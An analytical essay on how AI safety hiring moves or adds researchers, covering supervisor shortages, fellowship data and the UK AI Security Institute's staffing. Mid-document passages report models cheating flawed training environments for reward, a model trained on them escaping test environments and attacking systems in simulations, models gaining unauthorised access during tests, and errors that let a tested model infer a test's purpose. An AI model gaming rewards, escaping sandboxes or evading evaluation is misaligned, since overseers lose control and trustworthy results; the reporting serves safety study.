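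Axios doesn't describe any of these as safety hires, but they help show what people mean by a small pool. CSET estimates that the United States has 519,000 AI developers, so the pool is small only for employers who want somebody of Jumper's reputation. That smaller pool can hardly grow in the short run. Something similar is probably true in AI safety. The view that jobs move the same people is most convincing for the few dozen researchers who could found a new research programme, and much less convincing for an engineer who will build tests for language models under somebody else's direction.

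The field can lose some research to these moves even when everyone stays in it. Axios points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to agreements that stop them from joining a rival for 6 to 12 months, during which they receive their normal salary but have no active work. Nolan doesn't say whether any of them work on safety. If Ben were under such an agreement, he would work for neither his old employer nor his new one for up to a year, and the field would have one fewer researcher during that time.

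### Engineers who change jobs inside a lab

A frontier lab that needs more safety staff can also ask its own engineers to switch to safety work. Someone who moves from a product team to a safety team at the same company is an entrant to the field, and no other safety employer loses anyone. The lab may not create a post for the role, in which case the move wouldn't appear on a job board.

Anthropic temporarily did this on a large scale in spring 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun by Anthropic's security team in early April, to strengthen the company's defences. The company stopped developing most new product features and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is more people than Glass.ai counted in Anthropic's entire safety staff. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning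 to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

Only part of this was AI safety work. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which makes the models harder to steal. It also tightened the isolated environments in which its workloads run. Both changes deal directly with serious risks from AI. Other results, such as retiring old infrastructure, are things any large software company might do, and so is most work on reliability and privacy. Anthropic doesn't say how the 150 people were divided. If a third of them did AI safety work for two or three months, they contributed about ten person-years of work, and very little of it was research.

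Researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages of building a model, to safeguards and security. They are a better example of people entering AI safety from inside a lab, but Anthropic doesn't say how many moved or how many stayed.

Another part of the spring's work was closer to alignment research. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it appears to succeed. Some tasks have flaws that let the model get the reward by cheating. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and asked the people who built them to test and repair them. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks' environments for problems, including this kind of cheating.

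To find out what such flaws can do, the company trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. If these results are right, staff whose job was to build training tasks spent a month on repairs that matter a good deal for alignment, but these staff would not be included in any headcount of safety researchers.

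Anthropic published all this after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, so it had a strong incentive to emphasise its safety work. But it also admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Repairing a known flaw may need only a good engineer, while deciding whether a strange result is a flaw takes more judgement. A shortage of experienced people would therefore affect recognising flaws more than repairing them.

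So labs have a large source of staff for putting safety measures into practice, which a nonprofit the size of METR doesn't have. Yet if Barnes's list is roughly right, Anthropic hired at least two dozen experienced safety researchers from other employers, even though it already had hundreds of capable engineers. It presumably did so because those engineers could not easily have done the researchers' jobs. The view therefore looks stronger for people who lead research than for people who carry it out.

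### How quickly the experienced group can grow

The number of people available for senior posts depends on how many newcomers joined a few years earlier. If three years of work is enough to lead a project, any of the 300 technical staff McAleese counted for 2022 who stayed in the field could lead one by 2025. If nearly all of the 600 he counted for 2025 also stay, the experienced group could roughly double by 2028, although some will leave and his first survey missed people.

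The number of experienced researchers grows slowly over a single year. If funders created 100 senior posts at once, employers would have to fill most of them with people who already had such jobs, or accept less experienced candidates. If the posts were spread over three years, most could go to people who had joined as juniors. The view is therefore much more plausible for sudden hiring than for steady growth.

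Three years is a guess, and the right number surely varies. Hobbhahn was running Apollo at 27, and a researcher who comes from a related field such as computer security may need far less time than a new graduate. But until they are ready to lead projects, most newcomers need someone to direct their work. If Ben was training two junior researchers when the nonprofit hired him, his move may also delay their progress to that point.

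## The view that juniors are plentiful and supervisors are not

If nobody else at Ben's lab has time to supervise the two juniors he leaves behind, the lab may decide against hiring a third. Some people think a shortage of supervisors is the main limit on the field's growth. On this view, good newcomers are waiting to fill junior posts, while nearly everyone who could fill a senior post already works in AI safety. Funding another junior post would therefore add a researcher only if some supervisor had room for one, while funding another senior post would probably move someone from another employer and might leave that person's juniors without a supervisor.

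### Teichman's 23 interviews

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They came from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", and doesn't say how many interviewees held each opinion. Few of the interviews were about policy work.

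Teichman first attributes the selectiveness of hiring to limited supervision. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, so even a well-funded organisation can't hire everyone it likes. It looks for people who need little guidance, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute immediately. It also has to avoid bad hires, because nobody has time to put things right. It therefore relies most on having worked with the candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague who has. Ordinary academic references don't help much, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

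Each of these steps favours people already in the field. Ana, the engineer from the bank, might need no more supervision than a former MATS fellow, but nobody the employer trusts has worked with her. The employer could hire a transfer even if Ana would have done the job just as well.

Some larger organisations were exceptions. They had enough senior staff to supervise more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. An extra approved post there could add a junior researcher straight away.

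MATS has an interest in some of the report's conclusions. For example, the report recommends that fellows leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, which would make fellowships more useful to employers. But the main finding is somewhat more believable because it is awkward for an organisation that trains newcomers. It means that many of them will struggle to find a job.

Data on MATS applicants give a rough idea of how much connections matter. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, one of the unsigned analyses of the summer 2026 applications, compares the 250 applicants who named a referee at an AI safety organisation with the other applicants. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the first group as people they wanted to work with, against 7.2% of the second. Some of that gap must come from experience, since people with such a referee have often worked on AI safety already. Among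 applicants for empirical research who got as far as the mentors, having such a referee predicted who would be ranked only slightly better than chance. About 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked had no referee at a safety organisation.

So newcomers can get into a fellowship without connections. Getting a job without them may be harder, because a mentor who chooses badly loses ten weeks and an employer can lose much more. The analysis also records only where the referee worked, and a detailed letter from somebody the employer knows well could count for far more.

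### A hundred supervisors

Suppose the field has 100 supervisors and each can guide three juniors. Employers can then offer at most 300 junior places, however many people apply. If juniors need four years of training before they can supervise others, about 75 qualify each year, minus any who leave the field.

Now suppose funders create 20 senior posts that involve no supervision, and 20 of the field's supervisors take them. Nobody replaces those supervisors, so 60 junior places disappear and the field shrinks from 400 people to 340. If the 20 posts had instead gone to people from outside the field who each supervised three juniors, the field would have grown to 480.

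| Invented case | Supervisors | Juniors each | Junior places | Qualify each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 3 | 300 | 75 |
| 20 supervisors move to posts without juniors | 80 | 3 | 240 | 60 |
| 20 supervisors arrive from outside the field | 120 | 3 | 360 | 90 |
| Each supervisor finds time for a fourth junior | 100 | 4 | 400 | 100 |

The last row shows why research managers matter. According to MATS (2026), its research managers check in regularly with fellows, help with stalled projects and comment on research plans. A mentor who can leave those tasks to a research manager may have time for another junior.

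The figure of three juniors per supervisor could easily be wrong. MATS has about 1.2 fellows per mentor, but its mentors have other jobs and supervise for only a few months. A full-time team leader could presumably supervise more people than that.

The example also raises a difficulty for the view, because it doesn't explain why a shortage of supervisors would last for many years. If all 75 people who qualified each year became supervisors, the original 100 would double in 16 months. Even if only a fifth did, they would replace the 20 lost supervisors in the same time. Perhaps a shortage lasts because most experienced researchers prefer to do their own research, or training takes much longer than four years, or demand for juniors keeps growing as fast as the number of people who can supervise them.

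The shortage of supervisors is probably due in part to the field's recent growth. Many researchers were probably still too new to supervise when Teichman did his interviews, so the shortage his interviewees described may have been unusually bad.

There is also no general shortage of people willing to mentor. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme. Many of the rejected applicants may have had too little experience, and mentoring somebody for ten weeks is a smaller commitment than managing them for years. But if a good number of them could have supervised well, MATS was short of money or places for that programme rather than mentors.

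### What job adverts leave out

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Each has at least one label for the main skills the job requires, and many have several. Research appears on 43% of postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, information security on 19% and management on 14%.

Employers want different skills. Of 645 postings at AI companies, 49% had the information security label and 37% had the research label. At AISI, 54% of 215 postings had the research label. Among 349 leadership jobs of all kinds, such as directors and heads of department, 52% had the management label and fewer than 9% had the research label. Many leaders may therefore not need to come from research, although the labels cover only the most important skills and a director may still need to understand the technical work.

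These numbers measure what employers advertised for, not what they had trouble finding. A research job that attracts 50 good candidates and closes in a fortnight counts once, and so does a management job that stays open for a year. If the employer advertises the management job again, it may count twice, while a single posting can cover several hires. Employers also fill some jobs, probably senior ones in particular, privately without posting them on the board.

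The labels don't record seniority either. A posting with the research label might be for a recent graduate or for the head of a new team, and the view implies opposite outcomes for those two jobs. Testing the view would require knowing how long each job stayed open, how many suitable people applied, and where the person hired had worked before.

### Managers, operations staff and grantmakers

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by Weronika Żurek, is the most detailed account of shortages by type of job. In late April 2026, she gathered everything she could find on hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years. She also spoke to several people working in the field. She concludes that fellowships bring in plenty of young researchers, but that there are too few senior ones to mentor them.

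Żurek relies heavily on Teichman's interviews, so her review doesn't independently confirm them. She warns that much of it depends on material from a few people and organisations, mainly MATS and, for grantmaking, Coefficient Giving. She had been around AI safety for only four months, so she asked more experienced people for comments.

Żurek thinks research managers are particularly hard to find among senior research staff. She thinks they don't have to be great researchers, so some people who want to do research could achieve more by managing it. Some people who hire in the field would rather teach a researcher to manage than hire a professional manager, because they don't think they could teach the manager enough about the technical work to set priorities. When a researcher moves into a new management job, the field has one fewer researcher unless somebody fills the research post.

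MATS has heard about the need for managers since at least 2024, when yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people for its earlier report on hiring. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, cited those interviews on the podcast Into AI Safety when asked about the field's easiest opportunities. He named "amplifiers", MATS's term for people who manage research and help teams grow.

Żurek points out that an organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to hire more researchers, even if it has the money and the applicants. Employers usually want someone who is both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk, but they mostly find committed people with little experience, or experienced people with no particular interest in the cause.

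Grantmakers are the smallest group. Żurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even if 60 people distributed only $200 million, each would be responsible for an average of more than $3 million a year. Hazell says grantmakers often have to pass over promising projects because they don't have time for them. If a supervisor becomes a grantmaker, the field may lose three junior places, as in the example, though the extra grants could pay for more than three elsewhere.

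But it isn't clear that grantmakers need to be senior. 80,000 Hours describes a long route into the work, through technical safety and then management at a lab, but Hazell himself joined Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school. One of its technical grantmakers says even junior people can help develop its strategy. Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in one year, while Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Teams could hardly have grown that fast if every new member had needed a decade in the field. However, critics worry that policy grantmakers have too little practical experience of advocacy, so some employers may be accepting juniors because they can't get anyone else.

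Employers may also be looking in the wrong places. Żurek wrote that almost no pool of candidates outside AI safety had experience of fieldbuilding, which means recruiting people, running training programmes and helping organisations work together. When a reader questioned this, she said that such people existed but had no obvious community where an employer could find them. Another reader replied that environmental, labour and religious movements had been doing this work for decades, citing the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with a chapter in every state. An organiser from one of these movements would still have to learn about AI, but the objection is a good one, because a shortage caused by not looking outside the field is much easier to fix than one caused by years of missing training.

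There is also little training for these jobs. Programmes for work other than research expect to produce roughly 300 fellows in 2026, far fewer than the research fellowships. Training is starting to expand, though. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes a new track for founders and fieldbuilders, and the nonprofits Kairos and Constellation planned a summer residency for 15 to 30 generalists. If such programmes work, more of these posts could go to people new to the field within a year or two, whereas a shortage of people who can lead research would last longer.

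Even a senior policy job can be filled by someone from outside AI safety. Teichman's interviewees said that candidates often lacked direct experience of government and didn't understand how agencies or legislatures worked. Thousands of civil servants have that experience but have never worked on AI safety. They may need help with technical questions, but they wouldn't be juniors in the usual sense, and hiring one wouldn't take a supervisor from another safety employer.

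### AI in place of junior staff

If AI systems can write code and run experiments, a supervisor may need fewer juniors. The organisations Teichman interviewed expected that within two to five years demand would fall for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans. Some lab teams said the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers also got much more out of AI tools because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed. Junior engineers tended to accept it, and sometimes produced programs that had to be rewritten.

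These are forecasts by employers, whose track record at forecasting is unknown. A reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had come true and was told that MATS hadn't specifically checked.

AI tools could also make it easier to enter the field. According to the notes for *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Kidd, coding agents are starting to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Both effects could occur together. The tools would help Dev, the physicist, if he has good ideas for experiments but writes poor code. Ana has spent years becoming a good programmer, and that skill alone would no longer get her a junior research post.

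The best evidence that AI can take over some of this work comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattering agreement with the user. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again. The score measured how far the method moved the model from its original performance towards perfect performance on several benchmarks. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

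For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents at roughly $4 an hour each would cost about $130 over that time, not counting the graphics processors. One person working the full eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

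That makes the agents look better than they probably are. The human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. The best of that many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed an average of 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

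Another of their results is harder to fit with Teichman's interviews. Several of his interviewees' organisations expected research taste, the ability to pick promising directions, to become more valuable as AI did more of the routine work. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so on these problems the agents didn't need an experienced person to tell them where to start. They did depend on earlier human research. In both sets the agents began by reading it, and on the flattery problem 98% of their methods were variations of one published technique.

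All ten problems had benchmarks, but much alignment research doesn't. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) discuss tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is unreliable. One is deciding whether good test results mean that a more capable model will behave well in use. Another is combining many results that may all share a mistaken assumption. They expect people to keep doing most of this work in the early stages of automation.

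Bowkis and colleagues also argue that the mistakes AIs make in research will be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards a model for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be those reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, where the model under test can read it and infer what the test is for.

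The essay *Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful about doing without human taste. It suggests letting models try many ideas, including poor ones, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. That should work well where a benchmark can do the filtering, as in Anthropic's experiment, but otherwise somebody has to read the results. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, more than a person could check by rerunning them, and a separate AI monitor had to look for cheating. A supervisor who spends the week checking that sort of output has less time for juniors.

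AI could therefore let each supervisor get more research done while reducing the number of people who learn to supervise. In the example, replacing two of every three juniors with AI agents would cut the number of junior places from 300 to 100, and the number of people who qualify each year from 75 to 25. The supervisors might not notice for several years, since their own teams would be producing more. But an employer who then wanted someone to judge the agents' work would have fewer people to choose from and be more likely to hire one away from another safety organisation.

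## Whom the government institutes hired

Hiring at the UK AI Security Institute seems to support more than one of these views. The institute had almost no researchers in 2023 and now has a large technical team, which suggests that new jobs bring in new people. But its chief scientist came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer until September 2026 came from OpenAI, so it also seems to take experienced people from other employers.

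The institute began in June 2023 as a government taskforce chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. When he arrived, the science department that ran it employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to work there (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By that autumn there were 14, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament. In February 2024, when the taskforce had become an institute, Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year (*AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives over 30 for May. McAleese's estimate of 50 for 2025 suggests that the institute either only just reached its target or reached it late. By June 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff on its website, over four times as many as in February 2024.

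The total size of the AI Security Institute is less clear. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts it at roughly 100 employees, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. The newspaper's figure is probably too low, since the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The institute's own web pages can also mislead, as its blog page still gave its technical staff as "over 30" in February 2026 or later. McAleese relied partly on organisations' websites, so such pages could have made some of his estimates too low.

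Counting every official who deals with AI would overstate the number of researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer from February 2024, Bhatti (2024) put the institute and the government's AI policy directorate together at roughly 200 officials, almost nine times the number of technical researchers. Many of them worked on subjects such as regulation and international relations, and only ten worked in the central team that kept the government's register of AI risks.

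Most of the institute's 100 technical staff probably came to AI safety after 2022. If all of them had already been in the field that year, they would have made up a third of the 300 technical researchers McAleese counted worldwide. That is hard to believe of a single employer based in London, even if his count was too low. But some may have spent a year or two at another safety employer before the institute hired them, which would make them transfers.

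### The hires whose names are public

Geoffrey Irving is the clearest transfer. He led a safety team at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team before joining the institute as a research director in early 2024. Hogarth recalls a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that the taskforce might get some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Jade Leung also transferred, although her work was in policy. She led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence before joining in autumn 2023, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023).

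David Krueger ran a research group at Cambridge that worked on deep learning and alignment. He spent six months helping set up the taskforce, and by February 2024 he was returning to academia and AI safety advocacy. The rest of the field lost at most a few months of his time.

Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, joined as a research director to lead the institute's work on AI's effects on society. He is probably an entrant, though not a complete newcomer. Hogarth says he had long thought about these problems and had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. His hiring complicates the claim that nearly everyone who could fill a senior post already works in AI safety, because he had led researchers in another science and could do so at the institute from the day he arrived.

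Yarin Gal, another research director, is harder to classify. He led a machine-learning group at Oxford and kept his university post when he joined, so a headcount could easily count him twice or as a full-time employee of the institute. Whether he is an entrant depends on how much of his earlier research counts as AI safety. The taskforce also announced Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for harm to the public. Three months later Hogarth wrote that Chowdhury and the institute would find other ways of working together, partly so that she could continue with her other projects. A count based on the first announcement would include her as a hire, although she hardly left her existing work.

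Xander Davies, one of the more junior recruits, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. At 25, he leads its red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. He counts as an entrant because he did not come from another safety employer. But like METR's recruits from universities, he may already have been interested enough in AI safety to find a job in it elsewhere.

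The institute's managers have mostly come from other parts of government. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, had led the prime minister's domestic affairs team, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI and helped to establish the institute, succeeded Beaumont in August 2026.

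Nate Burnikell's appointment as chief strategy officer of the AI Security Institute in 2026 was a promotion, so it added nobody to the field. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) presents him as joining at the same time as de Zoete, but according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety at the taskforce in 2023 and has held several leadership posts at the institute since. He entered the field in 2023 from government work on the pandemic, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees.

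| Person | Came to the institute from | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, alignment | Transfer |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, governance | Transfer |
| David Krueger | Cambridge, alignment | Transfer for six months |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford, neuroscience | Entrant |
| Xander Davies | Harvard | Entrant |
| Oliver Ilott | Prime minister's office | Entrant |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | Entrant |
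| Nate Burnikell | Civil service | Entrant |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford, machine learning | Unclear |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Unclear |
| Henry de Zoete | Government advice and business | Unclear |

Of the eleven people, three are transfers, five are entrants and three could be either. Counting Beaumont as an entrant is partly a guess, since he may have worked on serious risks from AI at GCHQ. Three of the five entrants are managers from government, while transfers are more prominent among the research leaders. This fits the idea that employers can more easily hire outsiders to run an organisation than to direct its alignment research, but eleven people are far too few to estimate the shares of transfers and entrants across the whole institute.

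These eleven are also unusual. Governments announce senior appointments, and a recruit from a famous lab makes better publicity than an engineer from a bank. *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), another ministerial answer, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as places the institute had drawn technical talent from. Even a complete list of former employers wouldn't fully settle which hires already worked on safety, because most people at those companies don't. Someone who had spent five years making Google's models faster would be an entrant to safety research, even though they came from the same company as Irving.

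The institute says its technical staff have experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs. The New York Times mentions hires from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. Neither gives a number for any of these groups, so they don't show what share of the hires were transfers.

Existing AI safety researchers probably made up a higher share of the institute's hires in its first few months than they have since. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its team included people from Redwood Research, the Center for Human Compatible AI and the Center for AI Safety, which all work mainly on AI safety. It also had people with experience at Microsoft and DeepMind. The taskforce planned to present research at an international summit eight weeks later, so it needed people who could contribute immediately. After February 2024 the institute had more than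 two years to add about 80 technical staff, so it had time to train some of them.

Early transfers may also have helped to attract entrants. In the report that announced Irving's appointment, Hogarth invited applications from researchers who wanted to work with Irving, Summerfield, Leung and Gal. An engineer with several offers might well choose the one that came with a supervisor like Irving. In that case, his move would have added researchers at the institute, whatever happened to the team he left. The announcement doesn't show how many people applied for that reason.

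### Years of frontier AI experience

Early on, the taskforce measured its hiring progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 years in June 2023, all of them Rajkumar's. It passed 50 after 11 weeks, reached 150 by the end of October, and rose more slowly between November and January, to 168. Hogarth called this total the institute's core performance indicator, but the fourth progress report, in May 2024, gives only the number of researchers.

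This was a reasonable measure of whether the government could examine advanced models, since people who had trained large models would have been more useful to the taskforce than people who had only read about them. But the measure doesn't distinguish experience in AI safety from other experience in AI, so it can rise by the same amount whether an employer hires someone new to AI safety or a safety researcher from another employer.

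| Invented hire | Change in the measure | Change in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, after six years in a lab's alignment team | 6 years | None, unless his old job goes to an entrant |
| An engineer who built language models for six years but never worked on safety | 6 years | One more person |
| Dev, who has just finished his physics doctorate | None | One more person, unless another safety employer would have hired him |

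An employer trying to raise this total would have no reason to prefer the engineer to Ben, but a strong reason to prefer either of them to Dev. The measure is therefore a poor target for anyone who wants a government institute to train newcomers. However, there's no direct evidence that the measure changed whom the taskforce hired, and a small team preparing for a summit might have wanted experienced people anyway.

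The progress reports don't define frontier AI experience either. Dividing 168 years by the 23 researchers announced in February 2024 gives an average of just over seven years. Irving, whom Hogarth called one of the world's leading AI safety researchers, had spent eight years in machine learning in total. Unless the rest of the team had nearly as much experience, the 168 years probably included research well outside safety or the experience of people who were not among the 23.

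If anyone left in those months, the rise from 150 to 168 years is also smaller than the experience of the people who arrived. If Krueger had accounted for ten years of the total and the institute removed them when he left, it would have needed to add 28 years to report an increase of 18. But the total can also grow without any hiring. If the institute updated everyone's experience, 23 people would add nearly four years between them by staying for two months.

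### Exceptions from open competition

British government departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, which usually takes much longer than hiring at AI companies. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the candidates the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute asked the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help.

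The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The department argued that it needed a team urgently and that the specialised skills were not available elsewhere in government. The Commission then piloted "class approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people as long as the type of job and the selection process stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to complete several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments, later expanded the pilot and increased the number of exceptions the department could use.

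Such an exception could make transfers more likely. An employer that doesn't advertise has to find candidates another way, often through personal connections like those Teichman's interviewees relied on. Ana, the engineer from the bank, can answer a public advert, but she won't hear about a job that the institute offers only to people its researchers suggest.

But the faster process could also help Ana if someone told her about the job, since slow hiring was an obstacle for the career changers interviewed in 2026. Several technical interviews in a short time would let the institute judge her work directly, even if she had none of the usual connections. Whether exceptions favour transfers depends on how the institute finds people to interview, which the Commission doesn't describe.

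The Commission says exceptions let departments bring in specialists for a fixed period. Fixed terms probably suit an academic who can take leave from a university more than someone who has to give up a permanent job at a bank. They also mean that the institute has to keep recruiting, and that people who want to stay in AI safety have to find another employer when their term ends. Some staff described their work to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they never planned to stay long.

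Exceptions can't explain all of the institute's hiring. The taskforce was already recruiting researchers from labs and nonprofits in 2023, before the institute took its problem to the Commission. It also advertised engineering jobs on LinkedIn and invited anyone interested to fill in a form. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. In the civil service that generally means directors and their superiors, so the published exceptions would probably leave out most of the institute's researchers.

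Other government rules affect who can do the work after being hired. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff. It also reports that slow and restrictive security clearance can stop experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. In work on subjects such as biological weapons, that gives an advantage to people from GCHQ or elsewhere in government, most of whom would be entrants. The clearance rules can't bar all foreigners, since Davies is American.

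In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to reach more international talent. The office would have helped it recruit from the many engineers there who work outside AI safety. It would also have made it easier for people at OpenAI and Anthropic to join, since they would no longer have had to move to London.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays for research by people who don't work for it. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year*, on the institute's first anniversary, that they wanted to encourage "orders of magnitude more research by others". By then the institute had invited outside researchers to collaborate, offered rewards for new tests of AI models, and opened a grant programme on the wider risks of AI in society, with up to £200,000 for each project. Twenty projects received those grants in April 2025.

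The Alignment Project is larger. The institute announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, when new partners brought the programme's total funding to £27 million. That averages £450,000 a project if these 60 receive all of it, though some of the money may be for later rounds. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. At that salary, £450,000 would pay one person for about three years, before any spending on computers or overheads.

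A grant can bring someone into the field without anybody changing jobs. Suppose a mathematician who has never worked on AI safety uses one to spend half her time on an alignment problem for two years. The field gains half a full-time researcher, and no safety employer loses anyone. If she also supervises a doctoral student on the problem, the field gains a supervisor and a junior researcher, which matters if a shortage of supervisors limits its growth. She may need advice from an alignment researcher at first, but much less than a new graduate would.

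A grant to Farah, the researcher in a university alignment group, might let her hire a student from outside the field or buy computing time for experiments she could not otherwise afford. It might also pay for work that another funder would have supported, and so add nothing. A researcher in a neighbouring subject could also relabel existing work as alignment to apply for a grant.

The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to the number of entrants. One way to estimate entrants would be to check whether each grantee had published on alignment before the grant. That would work reasonably well for professors but badly for their students, who may have published nothing. It would also need a second check a year or two after the money runs out, because a mathematician who returns to her old subject has added some research but has not stayed in the field.

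Grants have another advantage if experienced people are scarce, because the institute doesn't have to persuade a professor to leave a permanent post, move to London and accept civil service rules. But someone who understands alignment still has to choose the projects and judge the results. Irving and his colleagues could spend a good deal of time on 60 projects, which would leave them less time to supervise the institute's own staff.

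### Exchanges with other institutes

Several governments have created similar bodies, and they plan to share staff. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test models together and to let experts transfer between their institutes. Britain and Canada announced secondment routes a month later. Transformer reports that Britain and the United States made a further commitment to exchange talent in 2025. Someone who spends six months in Washington while still on the London payroll may be counted by both institutes, even though the field has not gained a researcher.

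The New York Times reports that the American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026. The UK institute gets £66 million a year, about nine times as much at the newspaper's exchange rate. If the American centre spent all its money on salaries at the UK institute's £145,000 limit, it could pay for about 50 people. It also has computing and other costs, so it's unlikely to have moved large numbers of researchers with this budget alone. The centre could still affect a small organisation a lot by hiring two or three of that organisation's senior staff.

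In 2023 the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on ways for the public to influence AI, joined the UK taskforce on secondment. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would give up her full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She remains involved as vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Her change of role might lower the institute's count of full-time equivalents even though a headcount would still include her.

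After two years working on the institute's strategy, Brigit Goebelbecker was due to become the first chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026. The foundation is a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems and people, so she would count as a transfer between safety employers. But if she was new to AI safety when the institute hired her, working there also helped her become the kind of experienced manager that nonprofits say they can't find.

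### Another £120 million

In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This could pay for another large increase in staff, although the announcement doesn't separate hiring from other spending, such as computing.

The AI Security Institute's job board had eight entries that month. At least four, including one for research directors, invited expressions of interest instead of advertising a particular vacancy. The specific vacancies included an engineering lead, a workstream lead for research on the risks of AI agents, and a senior software engineer for work on chemical and biological risks. An experienced engineer from outside the field could probably do the software engineering job with some help from specialists, but the workstream lead would need to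 know much more about AI safety from the start.

How quickly the institute spends the money could matter as much as the amount. If it spent £120 million evenly over three years, its annual budget would rise by about 60%, and staff hired as juniors in 2024 could fill some of the new senior posts. If it spent it all in one year, its budget would nearly triple, and it would probably have to recruit many of its new team leaders from labs and nonprofits, as the taskforce did in 2023.

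## What happens to the job a researcher leaves

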